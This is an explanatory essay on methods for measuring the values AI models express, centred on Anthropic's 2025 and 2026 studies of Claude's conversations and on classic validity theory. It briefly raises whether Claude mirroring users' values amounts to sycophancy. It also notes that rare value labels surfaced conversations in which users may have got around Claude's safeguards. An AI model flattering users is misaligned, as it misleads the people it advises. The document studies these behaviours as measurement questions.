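# Measuring the values AI models express, and combining methods when no single one is enough

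## What an expressed value is and what measuring it involves

People ask AI models many questions that have no single right answer, such as whether to take a job, how to settle a quarrel, or whether an essay is any good. The answers favour some considerations over others, and researchers have begun to measure which. Anthropic has applied one method to its own model, Claude, in which a language model reads hundreds of thousands of real conversations, records the values that appear in the answers, and counts them. Researchers can use the counts to support statements such as "this model expresses more caution than that one". How far to trust such statements is a measurement question, and psychologists, survey researchers and epidemiologists have worked on versions of it for a century.

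An expressed value is a consideration about what is good or right that a model's response states or shows, judged from the text alone. Suppose a user asks an assistant for feedback on a plan for a small café. One answer praises the location and the short menu, calls the plan promising, and suggests ringing the landlord. Another points out that the forecast assumes full tables every lunchtime and that the plan leaves no cash for a slow winter, and advises the user to fix both before signing a lease. Both answers can be accurate, and a competent adviser might give either, but the first shows encouragement and support while the second shows rigour and caution.

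Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case. Two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of the plan's quality because Claude framed the assessment differently. Anthropic measured the values in Claude's answers but not the impressions users took from them.

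The words "judged from the text alone" matter because it is easy to confuse what an answer shows with what produced it. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, an earlier Anthropic study, define a value first as a consideration that "appears to influence" a response and elsewhere as one that "guides" how the model settles on it. The second definition is a much stronger claim. Caution in the café answer might come from the model's training, from a request for blunt criticism earlier in the chat, or from a bad plan. They acknowledge that conversations alone cannot fully determine a model's underlying values. A disposition is a stable tendency that would appear across settings, including ones nobody has observed yet, and it needs separate evidence.

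### Three claims, in order of difficulty

A frequency claim is about how often a value appears in use. For example, Huang and colleagues report that transparency appeared in 17.4% of the subjective conversations they sampled from one week of February 2025. A language model, the labeller, read each conversation and recorded its values. To accept the figure, a reader has to believe that the sample resembles the traffic it came from and that the labeller marks transparency where it is present and nowhere else.

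A comparison claim concerns a difference between two models or two languages. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 leans further towards caution than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such a claim also requires the two sets of conversations to be similar. If people bring riskier questions to Opus, its answers will contain more warnings even if the two models would answer any given question identically. Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, but this accounts only for the differences it recorded. The comparison can still be valid if the labeller gets both frequencies wrong, but only if the errors are the same size, which researchers have to show.

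A disposition claim would be that Opus 4.7 *is* a cautious model, and will be cautious when a firm has it pay invoices. No number of chat conversations can establish this, because the claim also covers behavior outside chat. That requires observations in the new setting, or in enough different settings that consistent results would be surprising unless the model had a stable tendency. Anthropic notes that its profiles match what users and staff already thought of each model's character, and takes this as a sign that the method tracks something real. The match is some evidence for the comparison, but weak evidence for a disposition, since users and staff presumably formed their impressions from much the same kind of conversation.

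The ordering is an example of a rule in educational testing. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, argues that more ambitious claims need more support but also tend to be more useful. Most people choosing a model want to know what it will do for them, which takes more support than a claim about what it did during one week in February. The Center for Assessment's *Recommendations to Support the Validity of Claims in NGSS Assessment (Part 2)*, on school science tests, follows an earlier scheme of Kane's and sorts claims into tiers: scoring what a pupil did, generalising to similar tasks, and extrapolating beyond the test. Claims in the lowest tier come directly from the test, while the others need evidence that no single test form can provide. The parallel with value measurement is loose, because a comparison between two models is not one of the tiers, but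 the step from chat to invoices is clearly an extrapolation.

### Constructs and indicators

Caution, like wellbeing and democracy, is a construct, a quantity that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer. They infer it from an indicator, a figure that they can observe and take as a sign of the construct, such as the share of answers in which a labeller records "harm reduction".

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, makes the same distinction for abilities. A score on a set of mathematics problems is an indicator of the underlying construct, the ability to do mathematics. Users care about the ability because it determines whether a model can, for example, file their taxes. Kearns also warns that when researchers used standard statistical methods to extract general abilities from many benchmark scores, the main "ability" they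 found appeared to be a proxy for model size. Similarly, a score for a value such as caution might turn out to track answer length, because longer answers have more room for caveats.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account of how to argue from an indicator to a construct. It describes an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) The correlation needs no defence if the test is used only to predict sweating, but a claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to be defended against rival explanations. For example, the test might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat at failure. The test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of "tenseness" and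 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with vocational aims or social class, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Psychologists now call the agreement with other anxiety measures convergent validity, and the lack of agreement with measures of other things discriminant validity.

Cronbach and Meehl treat validity as a matter of degree. In their example, a test is meant to measure creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of its reliable variation is unrelated to creativity. If it correlates 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, then, tentatively, at least 0.60² = 36% of that variation reflects creativity. Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the test's reliable variation, which is a wide range but more informative than just calling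 the test "valid".

### What goes into an observed score

A simple model covers most of what can go wrong with a single figure:

observed score = true score + systematic error + random error

Random error scatters results in both directions and shrinks, on average, as the sample grows, whereas systematic error pushes results one way regardless of sample size. Classical test theory, the older statistical theory of mental tests, defines the true score as the average over endless repetitions of the same procedure, so the true score includes any constant bias. Writing systematic error as a separate term distinguishes that bias from the value being measured.

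Here is an invented example. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers in language A really express caution. The labeller catches 90% of those answers, and it also wrongly records caution in 5% of the rest. Out of 100 answers it will on average mark 18 correctly and 4 wrongly, 22 in all, so the systematic error is +2 percentage points. In language B the true share is also 20%, but there the labeller mistakes polite phrasing for caution and wrongly marks 10% of the rest. It now averages 18 + 8 = 26, a systematic error of +6. Three runs might come out like this:

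| Sample | True share | Systematic error | Random error | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 conversations, language A | 20% | +2 | +3 | 25% |
| 10,000 conversations, language A | 20% | +2 | +0.3 | 22.3% |
| 10,000 conversations, language B | 20% | +6 | −0.2 | 25.8% |

With 100 conversations, random error is typically about 4 points, which is too large to draw a firm conclusion from the 25%. With 10,000, it is about 0.4 points. A 95% confidence interval around 22.3% then runs from roughly 21.5% to 23.1% and excludes the true value, so the larger sample makes the wrong answer look more certain. The measured frequencies for the two languages also differ by 3.5 points, nearly six times the standard error of the difference, although the model behaves identically in both. If the labeller had made the same mistakes in each language, this gap would have disappeared and the comparison would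 have been sound, even with both frequencies 2 points too high.

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error. If scores across a set of models have a variance of 10, and 2 of that is random, reliability is 0.8. High reliability does not rule out systematic error. A bias that is equal for every model does not affect reliability, because it adds nothing to the variance, while a bias that differs between models counts as reliable variation and raises the coefficient. For example, a labeller run twice over the same conversations will probably repeat most of its mistakes.

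In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) uses the term construct-irrelevant variance for unwanted but reliable variation that comes from another construct or from the method itself. His example is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading, so poor readers consistently score too low. Variation that comes from the method is called method variance. Messick's other main threat to validity is a measure too narrow for its construct. For example, a caution score based only on verbal warnings would miss the caution a model shows by asking for confirmation before it deletes a file.

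"Precise" can therefore mean three unrelated things. A figure may have little sampling error, and Anthropic's 2026 study removed most of that error by drawing on 309,815 conversations. The labels may be correct. Huang and colleagues checked this, and human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time. Or the interpretation may be warranted, so that a score under the heading "caution" reflects caution and supports the conclusions drawn from it. Even a very large sample with nearly perfect labels may not show that the interpretation is warranted.

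### Validity belongs to an interpretation

*Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* recounts that theorists in the first half of the twentieth century treated validity as a fixed property of a test, which a researcher could determine from the test's correlation with some other measure. Cronbach and Meehl saw a difficulty with this for constructs such as anxiety, because no other measure of them is beyond question. A psychiatrist's rating of a patient's rigidity, for example, is also a fallible sample of behaviour and may be no better than the test. A researcher therefore has to defend the inference drawn from the test, since "one does not validate a test," as they wrote, "but only a principle for making inferences."

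Messick widened the idea in two ways. He used "score" for any coding or summary of observed regularities, whether in persons, groups, institutions or objects, so a count of value labels in a model's answers is a score. He also considered what people do with scores, defining validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support both the interpretation of a score and the actions people take because of it.

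Kane turned this into a procedure. The researcher writes out every inference between the raw responses and the final conclusion, along with the assumptions each one needs, and then judges how plausible they are. Kane also argues that evidence for an interpretation of the results does not by itself justify a particular use of them. For example, good evidence might show that one model's chat answers contain more warnings than another's. A hospital that chose the first model because it seemed safer would still need to know whether the warnings are correct and whether staff read them.

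In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers test construct validity in the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. So psychologists' use of a scale is a poor reason to trust it on a model.

When no single measure can serve as the standard, researchers have to use several. Triangulation means studying one question with methods whose likely errors differ. Cronbach and Meehl do not use the word, but they argue that successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour count for more than the same number of predictions about similar ones, because a rival explanation would have to account for all of them. Two labellers from the same model family reading the same conversations are a poor pair for this purpose, because they may well make the same mistakes. Agreement between conversation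 labels and a record of what a model does with a file system would be stronger evidence, because those methods have much less in common. Psychologists have had a formal layout for such checks, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, since 1959.

### Human value scales, and whether they fit models

Psychologists mostly measure human values by asking people about them. In the 1970s, Milton Rokeach gave people 18 goals in life, such as freedom, and 18 ways of behaving, such as honesty, and had them rank each set by importance. Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values, later refined to 19, and arranged them in a circle. People who hold one value strongly tend to hold its neighbours strongly too, as with tradition and conformity, but not its opposites, as with security and stimulation. His Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a person in a sentence or two of concrete language, such as someone who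 likes to think up new ideas, and asks respondents how much that person is like them. Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers usually compare each rating with the respondent's own average, which removes this source of method variance.

Such questionnaires are easy to give to a language model, and many researchers have done so. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, put 55 items from the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire, to Claude Sonnet, both as direct questions and as requests for advice. Researchers disagree about whether the results measure the same thing in a model as in a person. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, call this the problem of construct equivalence. Scales designed for people assume fairly stable traits, but a model's answers can change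 with the wording of the prompt or the settings that control how it picks words. The reviewers therefore use "construct" to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses, without claiming that a psychological state underlies it. Even so, a pattern in questionnaire answers may not predict anything the model does elsewhere.

Huang and colleagues say more bluntly that a model's score for "extraversion", or for how much it values hedonism, is unlikely to be meaningful for understanding its behaviour, in part because models' responses differ systematically from human ones. This concern is worth taking seriously because Schwartz's circle summarises how people differ from one another. A model that fills in the questionnaire will always produce ten scores, but nothing guarantees that those scores relate to one another as they do in people.

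Human value terms seem to apply to AI models better than the instruments designed for humans do. Huang and colleagues found an apparent equivalent for every one of Rokeach's and Schwartz's values among the 3,307 that their labeller extracted from Claude's answers. But practical and epistemic values made up more than half of all the value expressions, and the human lists barely cover values such as "logical coherence" or "strategic thinking". A researcher who scored Claude on Schwartz's list alone would miss much of what the answers express, even though the instrument is well tested. This is the fault Messick described, in which a measure is too narrow for its construct.

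## Extracting values from real conversations

Anthropic has run two large studies of the values in Claude's answers, and both follow the same steps. Researchers sample conversations, discard those that call for no judgement, have a labeller record the values in the rest, group the labels, and examine where each group appears. The choices made at each step affect the final figures, and the two studies differ in several of these choices.

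### Choosing the conversations

Huang and colleagues began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from free and Pro accounts on Claude.ai between 18 and 25 February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers in 91% of them. The usual alternative is a set of test questions, which a developer can put to a model before release. Real conversations show what people actually ask, but they exist only after release, and usually only the developer can see them.

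Many conversations, such as a request for the capital of France, leave no room for values, so Huang and colleagues had a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rate each conversation on a four-level scale. Level 1 covers questions with verifiable answers, such as the compound interest on $1,000. Level 2 covers established knowledge that needs some adaptation, such as an explanation of photosynthesis. At level 3, the answer depends on the user's circumstances but good practice exists, as with a two-week itinerary for Italy. At level 4, the answer depends entirely on personal preference, as with whether to become a vegetarian. They kept levels 3 and 4, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44.0% of the sample.

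Because of the filter, every later percentage is a share of the subjective conversations only. The labeller recorded helpfulness in 23.4% of these, but the figure could be as low as 10.3% of all the sampled conversations if helpfulness never appeared in the discarded ones. The filter is also fairly broad. Huang and colleagues published their labels for two conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. One of them, which the filter kept as subjective, is a request for shorter product titles for a website that sells fake cakes and plastic vegetables. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a subjective conversation need not involve values, and give technical judgements in software development as an example.

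For the 2026 study, Anthropic again kept only subjective tasks, but it sampled equally from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai rather than at random from all traffic. This gave about 5,000 conversations for each of the 60 combinations of model and language. The conversations came from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's news report *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. Equal sampling provides enough data on the less common languages, which a random sample might barely include. But an average over the whole sample does not describe the average user, because English makes up one twentieth of it however many people write in English. The 2026 design is therefore suited to comparing models and languages, and the 2025 design to estimating how often values appear.

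### Recording the values

In the 2025 study, the labeller was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no list of values to choose from. Its instructions were to look for places where the assistant helps the user achieve something the user values, shows values through its own choices and framing, adds considerations the user did not mention, or redirects the request. The labeller wrote two or three sentences of reasoning and then named each value in one to four words. For example, if a user complains that their job does not match the role they were promised, an assistant that suggests reshaping the role shows "personal agency", while one that suggests treating the mismatch as a chance to build new skills shows "professional growth".

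Huang and colleagues used a stricter rule for users, having the labeller record only values that users stated outright, to protect their privacy. For example, if someone choosing between a resort and a campsite for a family reunion says they want to strengthen family bonds, the labeller would record "family bonds" but not "economic inclusivity", even if the user mentions what each place costs.

The labeller found an average of 4.0 values per conversation in Claude's answers and 1.48 in users' messages. It found no values in Claude's answers in 1.4% of conversations, and none in users' messages in 54.9%. Much of this gap could come from the different rules for labelling the two sides, so it doesn't show that Claude expresses more values than the people it talks to. When a separate prompt also counted values that users "strongly" implied, the share of conversations with user values rose from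 45.1% to 64.3%.

The rule matters just as much for the model's values. Huang and colleagues also ran a version of the prompt that counted only values Claude stated explicitly and ignored ordinary politeness and professionalism. With that version, "intellectual honesty" (2.6%), "harm prevention" (0.9%) and "epistemic humility" (0.8%) were among the most prominent values. The main prompt returned helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence for the conversation about product titles, while the stricter version returned no values.

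Huang and colleagues kept the everyday service values in their main analysis because leaving them out would have given an incomplete picture of the values Claude expresses. That seems reasonable, but it makes the 23.4% figure for helpfulness hard to interpret. Nearly every answer from an assistant is helpful in some sense, so the figure partly reflects how readily the labeller recorded helpfulness.

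They also classified how Claude responded to whatever values the user showed:

| Response to the user's values | Share of subjective conversations |
|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% |
| Mild support | 14.5% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% |
| Reframing | 6.6% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% |
| No user values to respond to | 35.7% |

Strong resistance, which includes refusals, tended to occur when users wanted harmful or explicit content, such as hacking techniques. It made up 3.0% of all the subjective conversations, or 4.7% (3.0 / 64.3) of those in which the user showed some value. The labeller recorded Claude expressing the same value as the user in 20.1% of supportive responses but only 1.2% of strongly resistant ones. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this mirroring is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

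The other WildChat conversation shows how uncertain these categories can be. A user asks ChatGPT to prove that Islam forbids foreign-exchange trading, then to write something trustworthy that says so. Both times ChatGPT summarises the disagreement among scholars and recommends consulting one. The labeller recorded epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise, which seems fair. It classified the response as neutral acknowledgement, but a human reader could easily have chosen strong resistance, which includes any refusal of a request under the labeller's instructions.

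The example also shows that the method can be applied to models other than Claude. Huang and colleagues published their prompts, so other researchers could run them on the rest of WildChat or on LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, and compare models from several developers. However, the people whose conversations are in those collections may differ from ordinary customers, so the results may not be directly comparable with the Claude.ai figures.

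### What the human checks covered

The study's 98.8% accuracy figure for the AI's values comes from 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback for research. Six reviewers checked the labeller's output on these conversations because privacy rules did not allow them to read the main sample. They judged it correct less often for users' values (93.8%) and for the type of response (90.0%). They checked the subjectivity filter on a further 90 conversations. It correctly kept or discarded 97.8% of them and assigned exactly the right level of subjectivity to 94.4%. The second figure is apparently the source of the 94% that the paper quotes for telling subjective conversations from objective ones.

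The reviewers thought of the values they would have named, then checked whether the labeller's list covered them and whether its reasoning read too much or too little into the text. Huang and colleagues chose this over independent labelling because two competent people would rarely describe a value in exactly the same words. But it is an easier test than blind labelling, because a reviewer who has already seen a sensible list may well accept it. Huang and colleagues did not measure how often the reviewers agreed with one another, which they list as a limitation. The 98.8% therefore means that reviewers found the labels acceptable, though they might also have accepted different labels from another labeller.

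Some cases were difficult even for people. If a user asks for a prayer and Claude writes one, "religious devotion" clearly shapes the text and so fits the study's definition of a value, but it is much less clear that the value should count as Claude's. Reviewers found this problem worse for real-world content such as marketing than for fiction, and the labeller too often recorded strong support when Claude was only writing persuasive text on request.

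The labeller was a Claude model, so it may also have been predisposed to see helpfulness, which Claude's training emphasises. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this but suggest that the shared training might help the labeller recognise the principles behind an answer. Both effects seem plausible, and comparing its labels with those of another developer's model would help separate them.

### Grouping the labels and relating them to context

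Open-ended labelling produced 3,307 different values, too many to compare one at a time. Huang and colleagues used software to turn each label into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then grouped labels with similar numbers. A language model named the groups, and the researchers corrected the names by hand. There are 266 groups at the lowest level, 26 above those and five at the top: practical (31.4% of all value expressions), epistemic (22.2%), social (21.4%), protective (13.9%) and personal (11.1%). The researchers chose the number five in advance, so it is not a finding about Claude's values.

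The five most common value labels (helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness) account for nearly 24% of all occurrences, while three quarters of the labels each appear less than 0.04% of the time. Huang and colleagues give "filial piety" and "national security" as examples of these rare labels. Rare labels can still be useful. Through a few of them, such as "dominance" and "amorality", the researchers found conversations in which users might have got around Claude's safeguards, and they passed these conversations on to Anthropic's safety teams.

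To relate values to context, Huang and colleagues counted how often each value appeared with each task and compared that with the number they would expect if the two were unrelated. Their measure is the adjusted residual:

r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − p) × (1 − q))

Here O is the observed count, E is the expected count, and p and q are the overall shares of the value and the task. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 conversations ask for relationship advice, 200 express "healthy boundaries", and 60 do both. If the two were unrelated, about 500 × 200 / 10,000 = 10 conversations would do both. The residual is (60 − 10) / √(10 × 0.98 × 0.95), or about 16. Huang and colleagues tested thousands of values at once, so they treated only residuals above 4.33 as significant.

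By this measure, relationship advice does go with "healthy boundaries", and discussions of technology ethics go with "human agency". The paper also uses the residuals to rank associations, describing the link between "historical accuracy" and controversial historical events (24.55) as stronger than the link between "creative collaboration" and science fiction (20.73). This reading is doubtful because residuals grow with the amount of data, so a higher residual may only mean that a task is more common. With ten times as many conversations and the same proportions, the invented example would give a residual of about 52.

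The privacy rules also meant that the tool returned only aggregate counts, so by default the researchers could relate only two features at a time, such as values and tasks, and could not easily hold a third constant. This matters most when comparing models. Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users in 9.5% of conversations, compared with 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But people used Opus for different tasks, about a third of which were academic papers and creative writing.

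Huang and colleagues compared the models within two matched tasks and concluded that Opus still tended to express values more. In creative writing, Opus did show strong support more often, in 58.7% of conversations, against 40.2% in the main sample (mostly 3.5 Sonnet) and 37.2% for 3.7 Sonnet. But it showed strong resistance less often, in 7.9% of creative writing conversations, against 9.4% and 10.5%, and never in software development. Its higher overall rate of strong resistance must therefore come from other tasks or from the mix of tasks, and someone who saw only the totals could easily have called Opus the more resistant model.

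### From free labels to a fixed list

For the 2026 study, Anthropic grouped the 3,307 values by hand into 339 and had Claude mark each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation, for a total of about 105 million judgements. The Decoder reports that the labeller was Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the three models being compared.

A fixed list solves the problem with helpfulness. When a labeller names values freely, a missing label may mean only that something else seemed more important. With a fixed list, the labeller has to consider every value every time, and every conversation has an entry in the same 339 columns. But the list can miss new values. It comes mostly from answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave in early 2025, so it has no column for a value that a 2026 model expresses and no earlier model did.

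Researchers can also combine the two approaches. Anthropic describes a tool called Anthropic Insights, in which Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user. Claude then groups the answers to open-ended questions by similarity. Outside groups began using the tool in a pilot in February 2026. This gives other researchers some access to private conversations, although Claude still reads the conversations for them.

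Generative Psychometrics for Values, a method that Haoran Ye and colleagues introduced in 2024, also uses a fixed list of values but takes it from psychology. A language model first splits a text into "perceptions", short statements that each express a judgement. A second model, trained for this purpose, then decides whether each perception is relevant to each value and, if so, whether it supports or opposes that value. Averaging these decisions gives a score for each value. For example, the advice "do not sign the lease until you have cash for the winter" would probably count as supporting security and perhaps as opposing stimulation, both of which are among Schwartz's values.

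This method has two advantages over Anthropic's labels. It distinguishes between a text that opposes a value and one that never mentions it, both of which Anthropic's scheme would mark as absent. It also works on text written by people, such as blogs, so researchers can score people and models on the same scale. Its weakness is that it relies on lists of human values, which are too narrow for Claude's answers. It is therefore better for comparing models with people, while Anthropic's labels are better for describing how an assistant behaves.

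### How labels become an axis

Even 339 columns are too many to read, so Anthropic compressed them into value axes. Each axis is a line between two groups of values that tend not to appear together. An invented table with five values and six conversations shows how this works. A 1 means the labeller marked the value as present.

| Conversation | Warmth | Encouragement | Rigour | Accuracy | Brevity | Position on axis |
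|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positions come from principal component analysis, the most common technique for this kind of compression. It starts by subtracting each column's average from the entries in that column. Warmth appears in half the conversations, so its 1s become +0.5 and its 0s become −0.5. The method then multiplies each entry by a weight for its value and adds up each row to get that conversation's position. It uses the weights that spread the conversations out as far as possible while keeping the sum of the squared weights equal to 1.

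In this table the best weights are +0.5 for warmth and encouragement, −0.5 for rigour and accuracy, and 0 for brevity, which appears once at each end and so does not help to separate them. Conversation 1 gets 0.25 from each of the first four columns, so its position is +1. The positions have a variance of 0.67 and the five columns have a total variance of 1.22, so this axis captures 55% of the variation. A second axis would capture as much as possible of what is left. A researcher then names each axis after the values with large weights, such as "warmth vs. rigour" for this one.

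Researchers compare models by averaging the positions of each model's conversations. If one model wrote conversations 1 to 3 and another wrote 4 to 6, their averages would be +0.67 and −0.67, which are 0.82 standard deviations above and below the overall mean.

A position near the middle of an axis is ambiguous. Conversation 3 is at 0 because it is both warm and accurate, but a conversation with all four of those values, or none of them, would also be at 0. A model that became both warmer and more rigorous might therefore not move. The Decoder reports that warmth and rigour tended to exclude each other in Anthropic's data, as did deference and caution. But depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candour and execution, so the middle of those two axes is especially hard to interpret.

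Broadly, Anthropic adjusts for task, topic and user-expressed values by estimating what is typical for that kind of conversation and studying how far the actual answer departs from it. If encouragement is common in career advice and rare in tax advice, an encouraging answer about tax counts as a bigger departure. This reduces the problem that affected the comparison with Claude 3 Opus.

Controlling for the values users express could remove too much, because users may express some values in response to what the model has just told them. For example, someone might start to insist on honesty after a flattering answer. Adjusting for that user's values would then remove part of the effect of the model's own behaviour. Huang and colleagues noted in 2025 that their method did not record whether the user or the model expressed a value first, and a control based on the whole conversation has the same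 problem. Basing the control on only the user's first message would avoid it.

### What the axes showed

Anthropic reports four axes:

- **Deference vs. caution** runs from accommodation and respect for preferences to responsible guidance and harm reduction.
- **Warmth vs. rigour** runs from positive framing and encouragement to accuracy and transparency.
- **Depth vs. brevity** runs from nuance and critical thinking to brevity and compliance.
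- **Candour vs. execution** runs from intellectual honesty and humility to results orientation and optimisation.

Together the four axes capture 15% of the variation. The Decoder specifies that this is the variation left after the controls. The share is small, but if the 339 values were unrelated and equally variable, any four axes would capture only about 4 / 339 = 1.2%. The axes therefore reflect a real pattern in the labels, though 85% of the variation lies outside them. Anthropic also built them from differences between conversations, so a value on which the models differ a lot could have little weight on any of the four.

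The axes also overlap more than their names suggest. Accommodation and respect for preferences contribute strongly to both deference and brevity, and transparency contributes to both rigour and candour. On each axis, roughly 250 to 280 of the 339 values contribute less than the average, so a few values at each end largely determine a model's position.

Anthropic gives the following positions, in standard deviations from the mean of all conversations:

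| Model | Deference vs. caution | Warmth vs. rigour | Depth vs. brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.14 towards deference | 0.17 towards warmth | 0.14 towards brevity |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.09 towards deference | 0.10 towards rigour | 0.08 towards brevity |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.24 towards caution | about 0.07 towards rigour (calculated) | 0.23 towards depth |

The calculated entry relies on the three models' positions averaging to about zero, as they should because each model contributed the same number of conversations. The result does not fit Anthropic's commentary, which describes Opus 4.7 as the model that leans most towards rigour, but the published positions put Opus 4.6 slightly ahead. On the fourth axis, Opus 4.7 leans towards candour and Opus 4.6 towards execution.

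Anthropic calls the differences between models small relative to the variation between conversations. The largest gap in the table is between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on deference vs. caution, at 0.38 standard deviations. If positions follow a bell curve with the same spread for both models, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were identical. A user would probably not notice this in a single conversation but might over many.

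The labeller also wrote a short description of how Claude expressed each value it marked, and Anthropic grouped these descriptions to find behaviours typical of each model. Sonnet 4.6 jokes, matches the user's tone and offers comfort without judgement. Opus 4.6 gets straight to the point and keeps to what the user asked for. Opus 4.7 challenges false assumptions, warns of risks without being asked and admits its own errors. These descriptions are easier to check than a position on an axis, because a reader can see whether an answer contains an unrequested warning.

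Claude's answers differed most between languages on warmth vs. rigour and on candour vs. execution. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it used polite language, humour and praise for the user's ideas. It expressed the most rigour in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Dutch answers leaned most towards candour and Indonesian ones towards execution. English answers leaned towards caution, rigour, depth and candour, while Arabic answers leaned the opposite way on all four axes.

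One possible explanation is that the labeller labels values differently in some languages. Anthropic tested this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, according to The Decoder. A good translation should keep the values of the original, so an unbiased labeller should give both versions the same labels. Anthropic still does not rule out some remaining bias.

Anthropic suggests several possible causes for these differences, if they are real. Training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, and some languages may have more professional writing in their data than others. Claude may also be following the conversational norms of each language, in which case some of the variation could be desirable. Users' age, profession and region, which Anthropic mentions as influences it has yet to study, could also easily vary with language even when the task and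 topic are the same. Giving the same models identical requests in several languages would remove differences between users, though it would not show whether training data or conversational norms were responsible.

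## Estimating how precise the conversation figures are

Most of the remaining doubt in the 2026 comparison of Claude models comes from the labels and the statistical controls, not the sample size.

### Sampling error

On the axis from deference to caution, Opus 4.7 sits 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 sits 0.14 towards deference, a gap of 0.38. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample average and the average of the traffic it came from. It equals the spread of individual conversations divided by the square root of their number. The spread is about 1, because Anthropic gives positions in standard deviations, and each model contributed about 103,000 conversations:

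standard error of one model's average = 1 / √103,000 ≈ 0.003

standard error of the gap = √(0.003² + 0.003²) ≈ 0.004

The gap is more than 80 times its standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.39. Rounding the positions to two decimal places adds about as much uncertainty as sampling does. The averages for single languages are less precise, but their errors are still small, at about 0.008 for each language and 0.014 for one model in one language.

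All of this assumes that the conversations are independent, which is wrong if the same people appear in the sample several times. Someone who drafts legal letters every morning will probably get a run of cautious answers, so ten of their conversations carry less information than ten from different people. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which such clustering increases the variance of an average:

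design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of conversations per person and ρ is the correlation between two conversations by the same person. If everyone in the sample contributed five conversations and the correlation was 0.2, the design effect would be 1.8. The standard error would be √1.8 times as large, an increase of about a third.

That would not explain the gap of 0.38. Clustering could explain it only if the design effect were about 1,900, in which case 103,000 conversations would give only as much precision as about 53 independent ones. Smaller gaps are less certain. On warmth vs. rigour, Opus 4.6 appears to be 0.03 further towards rigour than Opus 4.7, but the gap before rounding could be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.045. If it is 0.015, a design effect of 3 would be enough to make it indistinguishable from zero.

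The same user is also more likely to appear more than once in the samples for less common languages, because Anthropic drew about 15,500 conversations per language from two weeks of traffic, however few people used that language. The usual remedy is to resample whole users instead of single conversations when estimating the standard error. Only Anthropic could do this, because nobody else can tell which conversations came from the same account.

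The standard error also accounts only for the difference between the sample and the rest of the traffic in those two weeks of May. Exams, a news event or a change in a developer's standing instructions to its models could easily move an average by more than 0.003. Repeating the measurement in other months would show how much the positions drift.

Sampling error is negligible for common values but can matter for rare ones. In the 2025 study, the standard error of the 17.4% figure for transparency is only 0.07 percentage points. But Huang and colleagues put most of the undesirable values they found, such as "amorality", at about 0.01% of conversations, or around 31 of 308,210. Chance alone gives such a count a 95% range of roughly 20 to 42, so a value that seemed to increase by half from one week to the next might not have changed.

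### A precise gap can say little about one conversation

The gap of 0.38 is almost certainly not due to chance, but it doesn't help much in predicting a single answer. If positions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 for both models, the difference between one random conversation from each has an average of 0.38 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. Zero is 0.38 / 1.41 = 0.27 standard deviations below that average, and 61% of a bell curve lies above that point, which gives the 61% chance that the Opus 4.7 conversation is the more cautious one.

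The same positions show how much of the variation the choice of model explains. Opus 4.6 sits 0.09 towards deference, so the variance between the three models is:

(0.24² + 0.14² + 0.09²) / 3 ≈ 0.028

The total variance is 1, so the model accounts for about 3% of it. The equivalent figures are about 1.5% for warmth vs. rigour and 2.6% for depth vs. brevity. The rest is variation between conversations with the same model, including any noise the labeller adds.

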